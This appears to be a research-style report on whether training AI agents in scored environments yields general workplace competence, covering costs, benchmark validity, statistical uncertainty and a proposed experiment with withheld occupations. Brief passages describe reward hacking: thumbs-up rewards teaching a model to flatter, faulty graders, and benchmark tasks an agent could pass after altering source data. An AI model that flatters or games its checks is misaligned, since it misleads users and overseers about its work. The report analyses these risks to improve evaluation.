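Spending more money does not immediately produce more good tasks. One founder told Barber and Denain that the company's revenue was limited only by how hard it was to make more tasks at the quality customers wanted. The estimated cost also does not account for faulty graders. If 5% of the 450,000 graders reward the wrong result, the developer will have paid for 22,500 graders that train the model to do the work badly.

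Experts can write down only what they know how to describe. MBI Deep Dives' *Automation's Asymptote* quotes the writer Tom Reed, who points out that pretraining text describes most kinds of work but doesn't record anyone doing them. Code is unusual because the finished text is nearly the whole product. The steps a banker takes to close a merger mostly happen in calls and meetings, and a developer would have to reconstruct them.

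Some work cannot be repeated, even if its result is easy to verify. Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), calls this repeatability "grindability". A thousand agents can each attempt the same programming task in an identical copy of the repository, but Amazon would block them if they all tried the same checkout on its real website. Patel thinks this partly explains why agents have improved more slowly at operating ordinary software than at coding. A developer can build a copy of the shop, but nobody can rerun an election or a court case a thousand times to find out which decision won it.

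MBI Deep Dives also quotes the investor Sarah Guo, who argues that the most valuable work will be work that can be checked only with a firm's private data. Improving a model doesn't make that data public, and a model can't hold a licence or be sued when an answer is wrong.

Work also changes. If a fifth of the tasks went out of date each year, replacing those 90,000 tasks and training on the replacements would cost about $300 million annually at the first row's prices. A developer could easily pay that, but someone would first have to notice which tasks were obsolete. For example, after a change in tax law, an old grader would keep rewarding answers based on the previous law.

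### When models build the environments

Systems such as WorkForge, which need experts only to describe a workflow, can make tasks much cheaper, but the computation would cost as much as before. If the price of a task fell from $1,000 to $10, the first bill would fall only from about $1.5 billion to $1.1 billion, and the fourth would still exceed $1 trillion.

Erdil and colleagues predicted in August 2025 that within about a year AI companies would favour quality over quantity, pay a few thousand dollars per task, and rely on full-time experts who spent months on the work. In January 2026, Barber and Denain reported typical prices of $200 to $2,000. Xiaomi and Tencent have since described building environments mostly with AI models, though the largest American companies may be buying differently.

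Automation might help more with environments that are hard to build than with ones that are just expensive. Patel expects agents to improve quickly at operating software once models can make accurate copies of complex applications, and making the copies would also be good practice at coding. However, a model can only build a simulated office from what it knows or can find out. It could invent a supplier that always bills late, but it could not know which of a real firm's suppliers does so.

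*Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, proposes a way around this. It distinguishes a trained model from the method that trained it. A network trained on chess can't play Go well, but AlphaZero's learning method mastered both games. Forethought therefore expects AI companies to automate their own research first and use it to find a method that learns from as little data as a person needs. After that, 1,000 people in each job could record their screens and wear cameras, producing about 300 years of experience per job within four months.

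Many firms would refuse to share such recordings, because what they know gives them an advantage over competitors. Forethought suggests that an AI company could pay a firm more than it expects to earn from that advantage, or train a model that only that firm can use, but acknowledges that some firms might still refuse.

This plan still needs environments with broad coverage, but mainly of one occupation, AI research. Forethought concedes that reinforcement learning still seems to generalise fairly narrowly, and that developers may have to build environments for much of the research process. Patel finds it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn could discover how to give that ability to its successor. Reed's argument raises another difficulty, because to test whether a new learning method works on most jobs, the automated researchers would need realistic problems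 from those jobs, which they would not yet have. Forethought replies that a method that works on very different digital tasks would probably work elsewhere too, and that AI companies could test it on some real tasks.

### Training on live use

A developer can also train a model on how people use it after release. Tab, a feature of the code editor Cursor, predicts a programmer's next edit. According to Patel, it handles more than 400 million requests a day and learns from which suggestions people accept. In a 2025 blog post, Cursor gave an example of a reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for no suggestion. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. The model therefore learns to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%.

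Nobody has to simulate the programmer or write a rubric, and the tasks stay up to date because they are the users' own work. But acceptance is an imperfect measure of quality. Douglas said he sometimes rejects a suggestion that is 90% right and copies the part he wants, which a training program could wrongly count as a failure. He also called a thumbs up a potentially terrible reward, because it can teach a model to flatter people.

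Tab works because millions of people give the same kind of feedback on the same short task. An accountant closes September's books once, and it may take a year to find out whether she did it well. Patel points out that one employee's work provides far too little data for today's weight updates, and that a training run combining everyone's data is a poor place to store knowledge of how a particular firm works.

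He describes two methods that might help. In *on-policy self-distillation*, one copy of the model has the record of a week's work in its context and a second copy does not. Training adjusts the second copy so that its predictions on real work become more like the first copy's. This doesn't require a score for the week as a whole, but the second copy can learn only what the first learned from the record, so the method depends on how well models already learn from their context.

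Patel calls the other method "dreaming" and considers it much more speculative. The model would build its own simulation of a user's workplace and practise there. He compares it to EfficientZero, a game-playing system that would probably beat a human beginner after two hours with an unfamiliar Atari game, because it plays dozens of simulated games for every step in the real one. An office is much harder to simulate accurately than an Atari game. If dreaming worked, developers would no longer need to predict what each employer would want, because models would build the environments after they started work.

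Live training would be closer to what Silver and Sutton want, but mistakes would have real consequences. An agent in a simulated firm can pay the wrong supplier thousands of times while it learns. Few employers would accept that from an agent with access to their bank account, so agents would probably still need some practice in simulation first.

### What would count against each position

Rane's position is the hardest of these to test, because he did not specify where the limits of generalisation lie. The table gives a finding that would count against each of the others.

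| Position | Awkward finding |
|---|---|
| Mechanize: enough environments will produce general ability | Developers use many times more varied environments, but agents still gain little in occupations they have not practised |
| Douglas and Bricken: enough data for each task will automate white-collar work | Agents remain unreliable in an ordinary office occupation despite plentiful data and sound graders |
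| Patel: most jobs require learning that developers can't build in beforehand | Agents take over whole jobs at unfamiliar firms using only skills they learned before release |
| Sutskever: models generalise far worse than people | A model learns an unfamiliar kind of work from as little practice as a person needs |
| Karpathy: one score per attempt is a very poor signal | Training with only a final score keeps working on tasks that last weeks, without a steep rise in cost |
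| Silver and Sutton: agents should learn from continuing real experience | Agents with fixed weights, trained only in simulation, keep pace for years with agents that learn from their work |

Two dated predictions will provide earlier but weaker evidence. Douglas thought a drop-in white-collar worker was very likely within two years, a period that ends in May 2027. Patel said in June 2026 that he would bet on demand for human software engineers being higher in 2028 than it was at the time. He could win that bet even if agents learn the job, because cheaper programming could lead firms to order more software and hire more people to direct the agents.

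## What evidence would show that this training produces general competence?

To determine how much scored environments contribute to general competence, researchers would need to compare versions of one model that differ only in this training, using tests that measure competence rather than something easier. Douglas's forecast and Patel's bet can't settle the question because both concern finished models.

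### Does the test measure competence?

Psychologists use the term *construct validity* for the extent to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences for construct validity. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About half of the papers (53.4%) presented evidence that their benchmark measured what it claimed to, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review covers papers only up to 2024, so it does not include the recent professional benchmarks.

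Several kinds of validity matter for claims about work. *Content validity* depends on whether the tasks cover all the important parts of the job. *Predictive validity* depends on whether scores predict later performance. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) points out that for agents, this means performance after deployment. *Discriminant validity* depends on whether the score is unaffected by abilities the test isn't meant to measure. For example, an agent might gain ten points on an accounting benchmark partly because it has learned to save files in the right format. Bean and colleagues recommend testing such skills separately, which would show how much of the gain came from formatting.

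A realistic task can still have poor content validity if its grader checks too little. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) compares what a task requires with what its grader checks. In one task from the software benchmark APEX-SWE, the agent must write a script that uploads a file of user records. Six tests check that the script runs and puts a non-empty file in the right place, but none compares the uploaded rows with the originals. Hua and colleagues read the tests for all 25 public tasks of this type and found 13 tasks that an agent could pass even after altering the source data. If training raised the pass rate on these tasks, it would be unclear whether agents had become better at handling data or only at writing scripts that run.

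### Four kinds of evidence

The table ranks four kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest, according to how far the tested work is from the practised work.

| Evidence | Distance it tests | Rival explanation it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tasks from the training environment | A new task in the same environment | The model learned the quirks of one set of tools and graders |
| Outside benchmarks that played no part in training decisions | A new environment, and sometimes far transfer | The benchmark resembles the training work, or its content was in the pretraining data |
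| Occupations withheld at random | Far transfer | The model practised the same activities in other occupations |
| Work trials lasting months, judged by people who rely on the results | The whole job | Colleagues' help, or other differences between models |

Mehta and colleagues treat their 40 held-out office tasks only as a check that training worked, because those tasks shared tools and a grading style with the training tasks. The check is still useful because if practice doesn't help with new tasks in the same environment, there is little reason to expect it to help elsewhere.

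An outside benchmark is better evidence only if developers ignore its scores during training. Suppose a developer saves ten equally good versions of a model during training, and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The highest of the ten scores will be about 2.3 points above the average, so a developer who keeps that version and reports its score will report a gain that isn't real. Mehta and colleagues consulted Toolathlon results when they chose their starting model and the model it would imitate. After that, no outside score influenced the reward, the training settings, which version they kept or when they stopped. They could not inspect the starting model's pretraining data, so they do not claim that the benchmarks were new to it.

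Withholding randomly chosen occupations from training prevents developers from choosing, even unintentionally, a test that suits their training. The agent is still assigned its tasks in this test, so only a long trial can test the whole job. The strongest evidence would come from such a trial with two copies of one model, only one of which had trained in scored environments.

### How uncertain are the current figures?

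Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the freelancer on 38 of the Remote Labor Index's 240 projects. If those projects are a random sample of similar work, the 95% margin of error for a rate p on n tasks is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For p = 0.158 and n = 240, the margin is 4.6 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 11% to 20%. The table gives approximate margins for this result and three of Surge AI's. The margins for the changes are calculated as if the two versions of the model had attempted separate sets of tasks.

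| Result | Tasks | Rate or change | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 on the Remote Labor Index | 240 | 15.8% | ±4.6 points |
| Held-out office tasks | 40 | +17.5 points | ±16.7 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | +5.8 points | ±4.3 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 89 | +2.8 points | ±14.6 points |

The score on the 40 office tasks rose from 10% to 27.5%, or from 4 tasks to 11. Both versions attempted the same tasks, so the strength of this evidence depends on which results changed. If the trained model kept the four original successes and added seven, a split that uneven would occur by chance only about 1.6% of the time. If it lost all four and gained eleven others, the figure would be about 12%.

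These margins account only for chance in the choice of tasks, but an agent's score also varies between runs on the same tasks. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), improvements of 2 to 3 points are common when systems are compared, but can fall within the variation between single runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) estimates that reliably detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes about 36. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore separates variation in the agent's behaviour from uncertainty in the benchmark estimate.

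Training also involves chance. If Surge AI repeated its office experiment from the same starting point, the new model might gain two points on SWE-Bench Pro, or nine. Surge AI could measure this variation only by training more copies, not by retesting the existing model.

### An experiment with withheld occupations

A sufficiently large version of such an experiment could settle much of the dispute about transfer. It could draw occupations at random from O\*NET, a US government database. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) identify 743 O\*NET occupations that involve computer use and map the tasks of 43 agent benchmarks to the database. By their estimate, 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital, but these fields account for only 1.4% and 0.3% of benchmark examples. A test assembled from existing benchmarks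 would mostly measure programming, and choosing occupations at random would correct this imbalance.

An outside organisation would draw 260 occupations at random, then assign 160 to training and withhold the other 100. The developer would start with one model that had finished pretraining and a short general warm-up, and train copies of it in four groups:

| Group | Training occupations | Tasks per occupation | Total training tasks |
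|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0 | – | 0 |
| Narrow | 10 | 800 | 8,000 |
| Medium | 40 | 200 | 8,000 |
| Broad | 160 | 50 | 8,000 |

The ten occupations in the narrow group would also be in the other two training groups. All three training groups would practise on the same number of tasks, so any difference between them would come from variety rather than the amount of practice. The control copies would train on further text prediction with the same amount of computation. The developer would train three copies per group, twelve in all, to measure how much the results vary between training runs.

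All twelve copies would have the same number of parameters, so differences in model size could not be mistaken for differences in general ability, as they can be when comparing finished models. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the general ability researchers extract from many models' benchmark scores is often little more than a measure of model size.

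Every copy would then attempt the same test tasks, with the same spending limit, in a harness that none of them had trained in. The test should include many occupations, because an agent that fails one tax task is more likely to fail the next. If the test has 1,000 tasks, the pass rate is 30%, and results within an occupation have a correlation of 0.1, the margin of error is about 5.2 percentage points with 25 tasks from each of 40 occupations, but about 3.9 with 10 tasks from each of 100.

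Experienced practitioners would judge the results without knowing which copy had produced them, or whether a human professional had. Human work is needed for comparison because experts reject some of that too, as METR found when maintainers reviewed code. Automated judging would cost less, but the Center for AI Safety's judge overrated newer models more than twofold, and a similar error here could exaggerate the effect of training. Brand and Burnham also raise a concern about human judges, which is that little is known about how GDPval and the Remote Labor Index get evaluators to think like paying customers instead of judging by appearance. In this experiment, the judges could do the next step of the work themselves, such as filing the tax return or sending the quote, and record what they had to correct.

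A fifth group could practise with the same kinds of tools on artificial puzzles like CodeGym's. If this group did as well as the broad group in the withheld occupations, the professional content of the broad group's environments would have contributed little.

### What each view predicts

The main result would be a curve showing the trained copies' gain over the control copies in the withheld occupations as the number of training occupations rises. A second test would cover the ten occupations that all the trained copies had practised, but at simulated firms they had never seen. The table's invented figures illustrate what each view predicts, in percentage points above the control group. The last column is for the narrow group, which had the most practice in those ten occupations.

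| View | Withheld occupations, after training on 10 | After 40 | After 160 | Practised occupations, new firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | +3 | +8 | +15 | +20 |
| Coverage | +2 | +3 | +3 | +20 |
| Sceptical | +1 | +2 | +2 | +5 |

If the transfer view is right, the curve keeps rising as variety increases, even though total practice stays the same. Mechanize's comparison with GPT-3 implies this result. The coverage view is compatible with a flat curve, as long as agents do well at new firms in the occupations they have practised. A sceptic expects the curve to flatten early and much of the gain in practised occupations to disappear when the firm changes. Patel, for example, would expect the largest losses on tasks that depend on how a particular firm works.

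A rising curve would still need explaining, since many occupations share activities. Hua and colleagues group O\*NET's task descriptions into 18 work activities, such as analysis and record-keeping, that recur across occupations. If the gains in withheld occupations came only from activities that the agent had practised elsewhere, developers would need to cover a limited number of activities instead of hundreds of occupations, which would cost far less. Researchers could test whether this is so by also withholding a few activities from every training occupation.

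Researchers could also compare how much the model improves in well-documented occupations and in ones little is written about, such as marine cargo surveying. If it improved only in the well-documented occupations, the training would mainly be drawing out what the model had learned in pretraining.

If the curve is flat, Mechanize could reply that 160 occupations are too few, just as the language models before GPT-3 were too small. Each side should therefore state beforehand how steep a curve it expects and what result would change its mind.

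### What hiring tests can teach

Employers have long had to predict years of job performance from a short test. Their research distinguishes *work samples*, which are pieces of the job itself, from tests that are *signs* of a general quality that should help with the job. Asking an applicant for an accounting job to reconcile an account is a work sample, while an intelligence test is a sign. The National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (1991) explains that work samples should in theory predict well because the test is a subset of the performance it predicts.

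By this distinction, a benchmark of accounting tasks is a work sample for accounting. Someone who takes a high score as evidence of general workplace competence is using the benchmark as a sign and making a much stronger inference.

Researchers measure how well a test predicts job performance by correlating its scores with later performance, usually as rated by supervisors. Schmidt and Hunter (1998), in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, put this correlation at 0.54 for work samples and 0.44 for a trial period on the job. In 2023, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues put it at 0.33 for work samples. They attribute such revisions partly to newer data and partly to statistical corrections that had inflated older estimates.

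A correlation of 0.33 is useful but weak. If test scores and job performance both follow a normal distribution, about 61% of people who score above the median on the test will perform above the median at work, compared with 50% for a test that predicts nothing. The 0.33 is also an average, and individual correlations vary widely. For structured interviews, which Sackett and colleagues found to be the best predictor, the average correlation is 0.42, but the middle 80% of values run from 0.18 to 0.66. A benchmark that predicts performance well in one occupation might likewise predict it poorly in another.

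Work samples may predict job performance even less well for AI models than for people. An applicant who can reconcile an account can almost certainly remember last week's meeting, whereas a model may be able to do only the first. Sackett and colleagues note that people can improve at work samples through study and practice, and a model can practise thousands of tasks that resemble the test. The only way to find out how well a benchmark predicts agents' performance at work is to test many agents on it, have them do real work for a long period, and compare the results.

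Hiring research also distinguishes *maximum* from *typical* performance. In a US Army project in the 1980s, soldiers carried out set tasks, such as repairing a radio, while an observer marked each step on a checklist. Most people try hard for a short time while someone is watching, so these tests measure maximum performance. Typical performance, such as a person's average over a year, also depends on how hard they usually try. An agent's typical performance may fall short of its maximum for different reasons. An employer might run Fable 5 with a tenth of the budget it had on the Remote Labor Index and without the second agent that criticised its work.

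### Months of real work

A work trial could use one control copy and one broad copy from the experiment. The organisers would assign the copies to workplaces at random for six months, without telling anyone there which copy they had. The people who rely on the work would judge it. For an accounting agent, they would include the manager who uses the reports and the auditor who checks them. They would count errors that surfaced later, problems the agent raised without being asked, and the hours people spent supervising it.

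Supervisors' ratings are unreliable, so such a trial would have to be large. Sackett and colleagues put the reliability of a single supervisor's rating at about 0.60 on average and 0.46 for managerial jobs, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement between supervisors. Suppose training in scored environments improves an agent's performance by half a standard deviation. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, a trial would need about 63 workplaces per copy if ratings were perfectly reliable, and about 105 if their reliability were 0.60. Averaging three supervisors' ratings at each workplace would reduce the 105 to about 77.

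Even this trial would leave some doubt about what the agent had done on its own, because a colleague might explain the firm's practices or quietly correct mistakes. Recording the supervisors' hours would reveal some of this help. The organisers could also move each agent to a different workplace halfway through, to see whether it had become good at the job or had only come to depend on one team.

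### Cost and contamination

At the prices environment companies have quoted, the withheld-occupations experiment would cost roughly $73 million. It needs 20,000 training tasks and 1,500 test tasks, which at $1,000 each come to $21.5 million. At $480 of computation per task, training would cost $3.8 million for each copy and $46 million for all twelve. Paying professionals $100 an hour to do the test tasks and judge the results would add about $5 million. The total is about 7% of the $1 billion that Anthropic reportedly discussed spending on environments in a year, but it is more than most universities could afford. Using a smaller model or fewer attempts per task would cut the cost considerably, though the result might not hold for the strongest models.

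A bigger problem is keeping the withheld occupations out of training. *Contamination* usually means that a model has seen test questions during training, but here practice on any similar work would count. Even a developer that built no environments for nurses could train its model to imitate a stronger model that had practised nursing tasks. Training on data from customers' use of a model could also bring in withheld occupations. Outsiders could not check for this without access to the developer's records.

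Because developers can train on work that resembles a known test, the outside organisation would need to write new test tasks for each round and discard them afterwards. Developers can also distort a public test's results without training on it. Kearns cites a 2025 study that found selective reporting of commercial models' results had skewed comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard.

### What developers would have to disclose

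Outsiders could judge claims about general competence much better if developers disclosed:

- the occupations, activities and software in their training environments, with the number of tasks and attempts for each;
- the sources of the examples their models imitated, including other models and customers' records;
- the benchmarks they consulted during training, and how many versions of the model they compared;
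- the model's scores immediately before and after reinforcement learning, in the same harness and with the same budget;
- the results of every completed training run, including those that failed;
- any supplier that sold them environments and also helped to create a test they report.

Scores from before and after reinforcement learning would probably be the most useful evidence for the effort involved. A developer normally saves the earlier version of the model, and testing it costs little compared with training. Comparing the two scores would separate the effect of reinforcement learning from changes in pretraining. The other items might reveal trade secrets, but an independent auditor could inspect them in confidence and publish only whether a tested occupation had appeared in training.

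Developers could also obtain much of the evidence without a separate experiment. They cannot build environments for every occupation at once, so they could choose the order at random. If this year's model trained on 50 randomly chosen occupations and next year's added another 50, the occupations not yet added would serve as a comparison group. Changes such as better pretraining would affect both groups, so the difference in improvement between them would suggest how much practice in a particular occupation matters. To measure how much the occupations not yet added had gained from practice in the others, a developer would still need to train a matched copy of the model without the environments, because each new model would differ from the last in many ways.
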